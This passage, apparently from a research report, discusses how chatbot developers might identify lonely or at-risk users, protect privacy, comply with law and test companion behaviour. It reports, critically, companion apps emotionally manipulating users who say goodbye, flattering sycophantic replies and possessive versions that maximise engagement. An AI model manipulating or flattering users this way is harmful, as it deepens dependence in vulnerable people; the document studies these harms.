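Even a perfect age prediction would be a crude guide to vulnerability, because it would restrict a 17-year-old who is doing fine and do nothing for a 19-year-old in crisis. Putting someone in the right age category doesn't guarantee protection either. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an October 2026 test in which researchers asked the same high-risk questions on four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Only two of the four linked parent accounts received an alert.

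### A stored record of risk

A record that lasts beyond one conversation can connect a user's mention of losing a job on Monday with their question about doses on Saturday. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's "safety summaries", which are meant to do this. A specialised model writes short notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or others, and ChatGPT uses them if a serious concern arises later. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time", which it does not specify, and does not use them for general personalisation. The announcement does not mention any way for users to read or correct them.

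In OpenAI's tests of simulated cases spanning several conversations, the notes and related training improved the rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm, and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 70% of replies, or from 10% to 14%.

The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors. An error in a note can affect every later conversation until the note expires, whereas an error in a reply affects only that conversation. Someone who once asked how to help a suicidal friend might get guarded replies for weeks if the note wrongly says that they are suicidal themselves.

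Other people may also learn of a risk judgement. OpenAI investigates some cases in more depth using structured criteria, and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot, and what they would have said will then be missing from the record.

A stored score for loneliness or dependence would be harder to justify than notes about suicide risk. If a user has recently described a plan to die, the model has good reason to answer a question about medication differently. A loneliness score wouldn't help the model decide how to respond, because researchers don't yet know which version of the system lonely users do best with.

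### Learning about groups without profiling individuals

A developer can learn which groups a chatbot helps without finding out which group each user belongs to. The most direct method is a research panel of people who agree to answer questions and use a randomly assigned version of the chatbot. If one version is best both for people who live alone and for people who don't, the developer can give it to everyone without asking other users about their living arrangements.

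Linking more data makes a study more useful but reveals more about each person, so panel members need to know what they are agreeing to. When Claude interviewed people in December 2025, Anthropic kept their answers out of Claude's memory and removed user IDs from the answers before staff reviewed them. For sessions completed after March 23, 2026, Anthropic's terms allow it to combine the answers with aggregated summaries of people's Claude use, link one person's answers across studies, and share study data with outside researchers.

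The main drawback of asking for consent is that some groups will be too small. Suppose 5% of users are severely isolated, and 2% of them agree to join a panel, compared with 6% of everyone else. A panel of 10,000 people will then include about 170 isolated users instead of 500. The smallest difference in effect that the developer can reliably detect rises from about 0.26 to 0.43 SD, by the formula given earlier for unequal groups. Deliberately recruiting isolated people would help make up the shortfall.

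Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, analyzes conversations in aggregate, including those of people who would never join a panel. A model answers the same questions about each conversation, and the software groups similar answers and describes each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes four privacy protections. The model leaves private details out of its conversation summaries and its group descriptions, the software drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio recovered the known categories with 94% accuracy.

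None of this gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. When Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude use in 2026, it also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London try to identify users from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the specialists failed to identify anyone in two weeks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit assumed a weaker attacker than their study did.

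The protections also make mistakes harder to notice, because nobody in such a study can read the conversations to check whether a badly worded question has put them in the wrong category (Anthropic, 2026). Questions about vulnerability are especially risky. If researchers ask what sign of loneliness each user shows and don't allow "none" as an answer, the model may report one even when the user only asked for a pasta recipe. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions.

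Small groups can disappear too, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. Each study also draws a new random sample, so researchers can't follow the same people over time. They can learn what users who sound lonely talk about, but not whether those users become less lonely.

**Differential privacy.** This technique limits how much published results can reveal about any one conversation, usually by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, M the analysis and S any set of possible results. The analysis is differentially private if

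P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceeding the limit ε sets. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. Ignoring δ, seeing the results can raise that to at most 2.7% if ε is 1 and at most 60% if ε is 5.

Differential privacy adds little error to simple counts. If ε is 1, the noise usually added has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while a count of 200 lonely people in a random sample of 2,000 already has a sampling error of about 13.

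It is much harder to protect privacy when discovering topics that nobody listed in advance. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private counterpart to Clio and checks how many of the topics found by a non-private version the private one also finds. The total ε in the table is the sum of the separate privacy settings.

| Setting | Total ε | Groups of conversations | Topics found |
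|---|---|---|---|
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | About 3,700 | 72% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | About 300 | 8% |

Even the stricter setting allows the jump from 1% to 60% in the example above, but that is the worst case, and the real leakage may be much smaller. Google has since used Urania to study how people create images with AI (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026).

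Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared, but rare ones are at particular risk. In *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a newly discovered category appears only if its noisy count passes a threshold of 1 + σz, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z depends on the privacy parameter δ. If an analyst asks one question, σ might be 2.4 and the threshold about 12 conversations. Spreading the same privacy budget over 20 questions would raise the threshold to about 57. A topic with 40 conversations, such as caring for a partner with dementia, would then probably be left out. Chen and colleagues have a model suggest missing categories from general knowledge, but this helps only groups whose topics it suggests.

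Urania protects single conversations, but a companion-style user may have hundreds. To protect someone who contributed 300 of the conversations in a count, the developer would need 300 times as much noise, with an SD of about 420, more than twice the count of 200. The alternative is to use only a few conversations from each person, which loses most of the information about heavy users.

### What the law requires

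European law treats inferences about health as sensitive data, even when they are uncertain. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about physical or mental health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the customer may have bought them for somebody else.

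A depression or suicide-risk score would therefore very probably be health data, even when it is wrong. A loneliness score is a less clear case because loneliness isn't an illness, but a company that used it to predict depression would struggle to argue that it had nothing to do with health. The rule covers any processing, so a company can't avoid it by deleting the inference when the conversation ends. Explicit consent suits a voluntary check-in far better than a hidden score. There is also an exception for protecting someone's life, but only if the user can't consent.

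The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Anthropic judges its releases against draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board. Under these guidelines, nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about an individual.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers systems that materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness from these vulnerabilities because anybody may experience it. A company that exploited a lonely 40-year-old might still break the separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques.

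Kempermann and colleagues add that the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess serious harm to users' mental well-being. They argue that a chatbot covered by this duty could not meet it with safety tests that ignore who the user is.

American companion-chatbot laws require operators to know much less about their users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including a referral to crisis services when a user expresses them. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including personal information.

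New York's law also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and regular reminders to all users that they are not talking to a human. An operator can meet these duties by responding to the current conversation, timing the session and counting referrals. Neither law requires a stored risk score. The word "know" in California's rule may discourage operators from estimating age, since an operator that doesn't check will know of fewer minors.

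### Using the same signals to keep people chatting

A company that can tell which users are lonely can also tell whom to target if it wants people to chat for longer. A causal forest can estimate which users a warmer chatbot helps with loneliness, and nearly the same calculation, with minutes of use as the outcome, estimates which users it keeps online. These may be different people. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions were more engaging but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

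A promise to use the data only for safety is a weak safeguard, because it may not outlast the company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that its chatbot had told users who asked that it would not share their conversations without permission. But the company's privacy policy, which the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called "ambiguous", suggests that it can sell at least some of them.

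Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports a $10 million bid for the app's user data. State attorneys general say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), forty-two attorneys general have objected, and the court has ordered a privacy ombudsman to review any sale.

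Deleting risk scores offers more protection, because deleted scores can't be sold. But a buyer with the transcripts could cheaply produce new scores. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that price, analysing one conversation from each of 21 million accounts would cost about $10,000. Developers who delete scores therefore also need to limit how long they keep conversations.

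A company can also give up some ways of profiting from what it infers. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that adults on the cheaper plans may see advertisements but teenagers currently do not. This policy prevents OpenAI from selling advertisers access to users it has identified as teenagers. It also gives OpenAI a financial reason to classify fewer people as under 18, so outsiders should check how often teenagers are classified as adults and adults as teenagers.

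A company may exploit vulnerable users even if it never measures vulnerability. Suppose its software tries several versions of a chatbot on each user and keeps the one they use longest. If lonely people chat longest with the most possessive version, the software will give them that version without recording that they are lonely. Limits on data won't prevent this if the company still chooses versions by how long they keep people chatting.

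If a company keeps a risk score, an auditor could test whether acting on it increases use. Users just above the threshold for a flag should be very similar to users just below it, so if the flagged users go on to chat for longer, the company's response to the flag is probably the reason. Some increase might be harmless, for instance if a person in crisis stays to read about sources of help, so the auditor would also need to see what the chatbot did differently. The company would have to keep the scores until the audit was finished, which conflicts with deleting them quickly.

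## Changing the model's behaviour and testing the change

A company that compares versions of its chatbot by how long people keep chatting could run the same comparison with later loneliness as the outcome. It would have to decide which behaviours to vary and for whom, and avoid hurting people attached to the version they already have.

### What a developer can vary

| Behaviour | Who should get it, on present evidence |
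|---|---|
| Warmth | Everyone gets the same default, which users can adjust |
| Claims to have feelings | Nobody |
| Flattery and automatic agreement | Nobody |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Anyone who wants it |
| Messages that the chatbot sends first | Only people who ask for them |
| Reminders to take a break | Anyone who wants them |
| Encouragement to contact people | Perhaps only some users, which a trial could test |
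| Referral to crisis services | Anyone who describes a crisis |

The best evidence concerns warmth, because Kirk and colleagues randomised it. The warmer chatbots increased attachment without improving health. They slightly improved people's mood after each chat, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit faded over the month. People also rated them no more helpful than the colder ones. Warmth may matter more when a chatbot is used for a practical task. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people with an empathetic exercise coach tended to walk more than people with a plain one, but 18 participants dropped out before the six weeks ended.

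Kirk's team made the chatbot warmer and also made it claim emotions and lived experience, so their trial can't separate the effects of the two changes. After a month with the warmer versions, people believed more strongly, by 4.9 points out of 100, that AI really is conscious. A chatbot can be friendly without claiming to have feelings, and no trial of companion-style use has shown a benefit that depends on such claims.

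The model's tendency to agree with users is harder to fix because users like it. Platformer describes research in which people gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed their behaviour, trusted them more and were more willing to use them again. The chatbots rarely encouraged anyone to consider another person's point of view, which could prolong a user's quarrel with a sister, for example. Probably no group needs more flattery, so this change should apply to all users.

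Participants in Kirk's trial clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, but it had almost no effect on how much participants liked the chatbot and no detectable effect on their health. None of the trials in the earlier sections varied whether the chatbot sent the first message. Such messages could comfort someone on a bad evening or draw them back to the chatbot when they had other plans.

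Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that 11% to 20% of users explicitly say goodbye, and that companion apps often respond with emotional manipulation. A developer can remove this manipulation for everyone without knowing who is vulnerable.

New York and California require reminders that the chatbot isn't human, but researchers say the evidence doesn't show that such reminders prevent attachment (University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). People can know that they are talking to software and still be attached to it.

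Encouraging users to contact other people is the most plausible behaviour to tailor to the user. Zhang and colleagues found an association between time with others and well-being, so this encouragement might help, but it could also hurt people who have nobody to call.

### Letting users choose

User settings avoid much of the objection that tailoring is paternalistic, and some evidence suggests that choice matters. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. Because people chose before the assignment, it could not have affected their choice, so the choice is a true moderator.

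Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI's advantage in satisfaction was only 0.52 points, and it had no significant advantage in empathy or enjoyment. A language model rated the AI as equally empathetic in both groups' transcripts, so the difference seems to come from how people received the replies.

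But choices also depend on experience. After the conversation, 70% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues also analysed the 28-day trial with OpenAI, and found that daily chats shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the chats were personal. A setting a user picks after a year of nightly conversations is therefore partly a product of those conversations. One compromise is to respect the setting but ask the user again from time to time, outside the chat.

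### What developers do now

OpenAI has published the most about its practice. On October 3, 2025, it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) states that more than 170 mental health experts helped, and that replies that fell short of the desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. The company now treats emotional reliance as a safety problem. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, if someone uses ChatGPT as a main source of emotional support, the model should encourage them to contact real people and seek professional help.

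An adult can name a Trusted Contact in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept the role. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT first tells the user that it may alert the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. OpenAI's reviewers aim to check each case within an hour. Users choose this feature in advance and can remove the contact at any time, so it is much less paternalistic than an alert a company sends on its own initiative.

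OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on August 18, 2026. Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the chatbot must not suggest it has feelings for the user. Parents can block access at set times, and OpenAI has extended its alerts to eating disorders. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested the teenage version and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

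Elgan objects that OpenAI is withholding protections from adults that it knows how to provide. He has a good case for stopping the chatbot from claiming to have feelings, since adults would lose little. His argument is weaker for blocking use at certain hours, which would take a decision away from adults who can make it themselves.

Character.AI went further with minors. According to Do and colleagues, it first limited under-18s to two hours of conversation a day, then removed their access to open-ended chat in late 2025. Protecting one group can also affect everyone else. Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors, but the change also applied to paying adults outside Italy.

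Developers publish little about what happens to users after such changes. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance by having a language model grade ChatGPT's replies against company policy. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that compliance rose from 50% to 97% with the October 2025 update. If ChatGPT gently tells an attached user to spend more time with friends, the reply passes, but the test doesn't show whether the user then calls a friend or feels dismissed and calls nobody. In its August 2026 update, OpenAI still reported scores on challenging prompts.

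In 2025, OpenAI worked with MIT to measure outcomes in people through the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues and an accompanying analysis of real conversations, which *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes. But neither study tested the October changes. Anthropic's studies of Claude conversations can't show how changes to Claude affect people, because they don't follow the same people over time. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be more useful if it included outcomes such as loneliness among users randomly assigned to different versions of the model.

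### Grief after updates and shutdowns

Making a companion less warm to protect someone may itself cause harm. Do and colleagues examined 19 changes and shutdowns using 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit forums about the affected products. They used software to check each post or comment for expressions of anxiety, stress, loneliness and so on. They compared the two weeks after each event with the 90 days before it, using three other forums, including one about films, to correct for general trends.

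| Expressed in posts | Change in odds when the disruption began | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10% | 0% to +21% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | −1% to +25% |
| Stress | +6% | 0% to +12% |

If 2% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, a 12% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. When a change removed something that users relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or kind of role-play, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% (interval 10% to 91%). The odds of expressing loneliness rose by 49% more (interval 7% to 108%) where companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export chats or keep the old version for a while.

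These figures describe forums rather than individuals. An unpopular update brings upset people to a forum, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if no regular member feels worse. Do and colleagues also selected most of the events partly because users had reacted badly, so the average response is probably larger than it would be for a typical update. They found no sign that reactions were worse after changes affecting minors or people with health problems, but with only 19 events they could easily have missed a difference.

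De Freitas's team found a similar pattern in 54,861 posts about two updates. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika removed erotic role-play, and from 20% to 33% after GPT-5 replaced the warmer GPT-4o. Among posts that expressed a loss of attachment, 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health. OpenAI had announced its update beforehand and Replika had not, but the products also attract different users, so the comparison can't show that advance notice helped.

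*No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on notice. In this experiment, 26 people talked to an AI companion that then ended the interaction with or without warning. Those who were warned felt less loss. Kim and colleagues report a larger effect among strongly attached people (1.55 SD) than among the others (0.81 SD). But if the four groups (warned or not, strongly attached or not) were about equal in size, each had only six or seven people, and the 0.74 SD difference between the effects has a standard error of around 0.85. Warning probably helps, but the experiment is too small to show whom it helps most.

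Users can experience a model's removal as abrupt even when they have had notice. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it in August 2025, then retired it for good in February 2026. *Abrupt Termination*, a clinician's essay, reports that many users still experienced the final removal as abrupt. Users also objected to losing their choice of model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* analyses 1,482 posts from the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% concerned reliance on it for work or other tasks. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

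For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) read about 800 Reddit posts on the end of relationships with AI companions. People who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to fix it. One person repeatedly loaded old conversations into the chatbot, knowing that the companion would "die again". People who ended the relationship themselves expressed more closure, perhaps because they were ready to leave.

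### Switching a user to a cooler mode

Suppose a classifier flags users as dependent, and the developer responds by making the chatbot more formal. If its precision is 7%, like that of the classifier in the earlier example, 93 of every 100 people who lose their warm companion will have lost it by mistake. The other seven may be the ones who find the loss hardest. In Kirk's trial, 16% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. The grief studies suggest some further cautions:

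- Change the harmful behaviour and leave the rest alone. A chatbot can stop pleading with people to stay without losing its name, its memory or its sense of humour.
- Try a cooler default on new users first, because they have no earlier version to miss.
- Tell existing users what will change, when and whether they can change it back. An unexplained change invites them to spend weeks trying to restore the old companion.
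- Don't make the change in the middle of a crisis. Do and colleagues note complaints from ChatGPT users whose sensitive conversations moved to a different model partway through. If a safer model has to take over, it should keep the context and acknowledge what the person has just said.
- Offer some help with the transition, such as a readable copy of past chats or a period in which both versions are available. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of the paper by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, lists both among its recommendations.

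A user who discovers that the company has put them in a "vulnerable user mode" may feel judged and start hiding their distress. The company can avoid the label by naming the feature for what it does, such as "help me keep in touch", and offering it to everyone.

### A design from signal to outcome

A developer could, for example, test the effect of encouraging users to contact people. When someone says they are lonely, the chatbot asks whether there is anyone they would like to see more of. The user's answer is the signal, so the developer doesn't have to infer one. One version of the chatbot then carries on as usual, while the other offers to help with one small step, such as a message to a former colleague, and drops the subject if the user declines.

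The proposed rule offers this help only to people who name somebody. It could be wrong, because people with nobody to name might benefit most from help finding company. The developer can test the rule as follows.

**Simulated users.** Before testing with people, the developer has a language model play users who differ in vulnerability. One has plenty of friends but is having a bad week, one is housebound, one has just lost her husband, and one mentions nobody except a violent former partner. The chatbot must not encourage that last user to contact the former partner. Simulated users don't become lonely or attached, so these tests can give the developer reason to reject a version of the chatbot, but they can't show that it helps people.

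The developer then recruits volunteers, has the chatbot ask them all the same question, groups them by answer, and randomly assigns half of each group to each version. People who name nobody can also get the suggestions this way, so the developer can find out whether excluding them is a mistake.

The main outcome is the three-question loneliness score after eight weeks. Volunteers report it in a survey outside the app so that those who stopped chatting can also answer. The researchers also ask how often volunteers met somebody in person and whether they felt judged by the suggestions. They don't use time spent chatting as a measure of success, because a suggestion that works may lead people to chat less.

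The researchers should decide in advance which groups to compare. The main comparison is between people who named somebody and people who didn't. The researchers should also check whether the chatbot serves some groups worse than others. For example, if it misreads "nobody" as "somebody" twice as often for people writing in a second language, those people will get unsuitable suggestions twice as often, even if the rule works well on average.

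**Stopping rules.** People outside the product team should monitor the results and be able to stop the trial. If they check five times and act whenever p is below 0.05, they have about a 14% chance of reacting to a difference that doesn't exist. Requiring p below about 0.016 each time reduces that to 5%. They may reasonably set a looser threshold for harm than for benefit, and they can stop the suggestions in one group while continuing in the other. When a rare crisis occurs, a clinician should read the case at once, without waiting for statistics, and pause the trial if the chatbot's replies may have contributed.

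### What the tailoring rule is worth

Suppose 8,000 volunteers finish the trial, and the average loneliness scores after eight weeks are these, where lower is better.

| Answer | People | Usual version | With suggestions | Effect of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named somebody | 6,000 | 4.60 | 4.48 | −0.12 |
| Named nobody | 2,000 | 6.20 | 6.32 | +0.12 |

The value of a rule is the average outcome if everyone got the version that the rule picks for them. Write Aᵢ for the version that person i got at random, π(Xᵢ) for the version the rule would have given them, and Yᵢ for their score. The estimate for N people is

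V̂(π) = (1/N) Σ 1[Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)] × Yᵢ / P(Aᵢ)

The term 1[Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)] is 1 if the two versions match and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only people who happened to get what the rule would have given them. P(Aᵢ) is the probability of getting that version. Here it is one half, so each of these people counts twice, once for themselves and once for a similar person who got the other version. For the proposed rule, they are the 3,000 people who named somebody and got suggestions, and the 1,000 who named nobody and got the usual version:

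(2 × 3,000 × 4.48 + 2 × 1,000 × 6.20)/8,000 = 4.91

The same data give the value of treating everyone alike.

| Rule | Average loneliness |
|---|---|
| Usual version for everyone | 5.00 |
| Suggestions for everyone | 4.94 |
| Suggestions only for people who named somebody | 4.91 |

Most of the benefit comes from having suggestions at all, and tailoring them adds only 0.03 points. The rule treats 25% of people differently from "suggestions for everyone" and spares them 0.12 points of harm, so the gain across everyone is 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03.

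With an SD of 1.34 points, the effect among the 2,000 people who named nobody has a standard error of 1.34 × 2/√2,000, or 0.06. Adjusting for starting loneliness could reduce this to about 0.04 if starting and final scores correlate at .73. The 95% interval for the harm avoided would then be 0.04 to 0.20 points, and the interval for the average gain from tailoring across all users would be 0.01 to 0.05 points.

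Whether an average gain of 0.03 points is worthwhile depends on whose point of view one takes. The gain is tiny, but it all goes to the loneliest quarter of users, and the only burden is a question that many people may be glad to answer. The same gain would be much harder to justify if the rule needed a stored psychological profile.

Researchers should choose a rule with one part of the data and estimate its value with the rest, as with an honest causal tree. Suppose they instead use all 8,000 people for both, splitting them into ten equal groups and giving each group whichever version did better in that group during the trial. Even if the suggestions had no effect on anybody, this rule would appear to lower loneliness by about 0.04 points compared with the usual version, which is more than the gain from tailoring in the example.

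### Confirming the rule and repeating the test

Before adopting the rule, the developer should compare it directly with the best uniform policy, because the first trial didn't test the rule as a whole. In one arm, all the new volunteers get suggestions; in the other, the tailored rule determines who gets them. The three-quarters of volunteers who name somebody get the same treatment in both arms, so including them in the comparison mostly adds noise. With 8,000 people, the overall difference of 0.03 points has a standard error of 0.03.

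If the researchers record the answer in both arms, they can compare just the 2,000 people who named nobody and multiply the difference by 0.25, which halves the standard error to 0.015. They would need 32,000 people to reach the same precision by comparing everybody.

The result applies to the model that the researchers tested. Do and colleagues recount that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and that OpenAI withdrew it within days. After a change like that, the same rule could lead to quite different conversations. For example, the chatbot might agree with every reason a user gives for not calling anyone. A developer can rerun the simulated conversations before each update, and keep randomly assigning some consenting users to the usual version or the one with suggestions to estimate the effect again with the new model. If the suggestions stop helping, the developer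 should withdraw them and give notice to users who rely on them.
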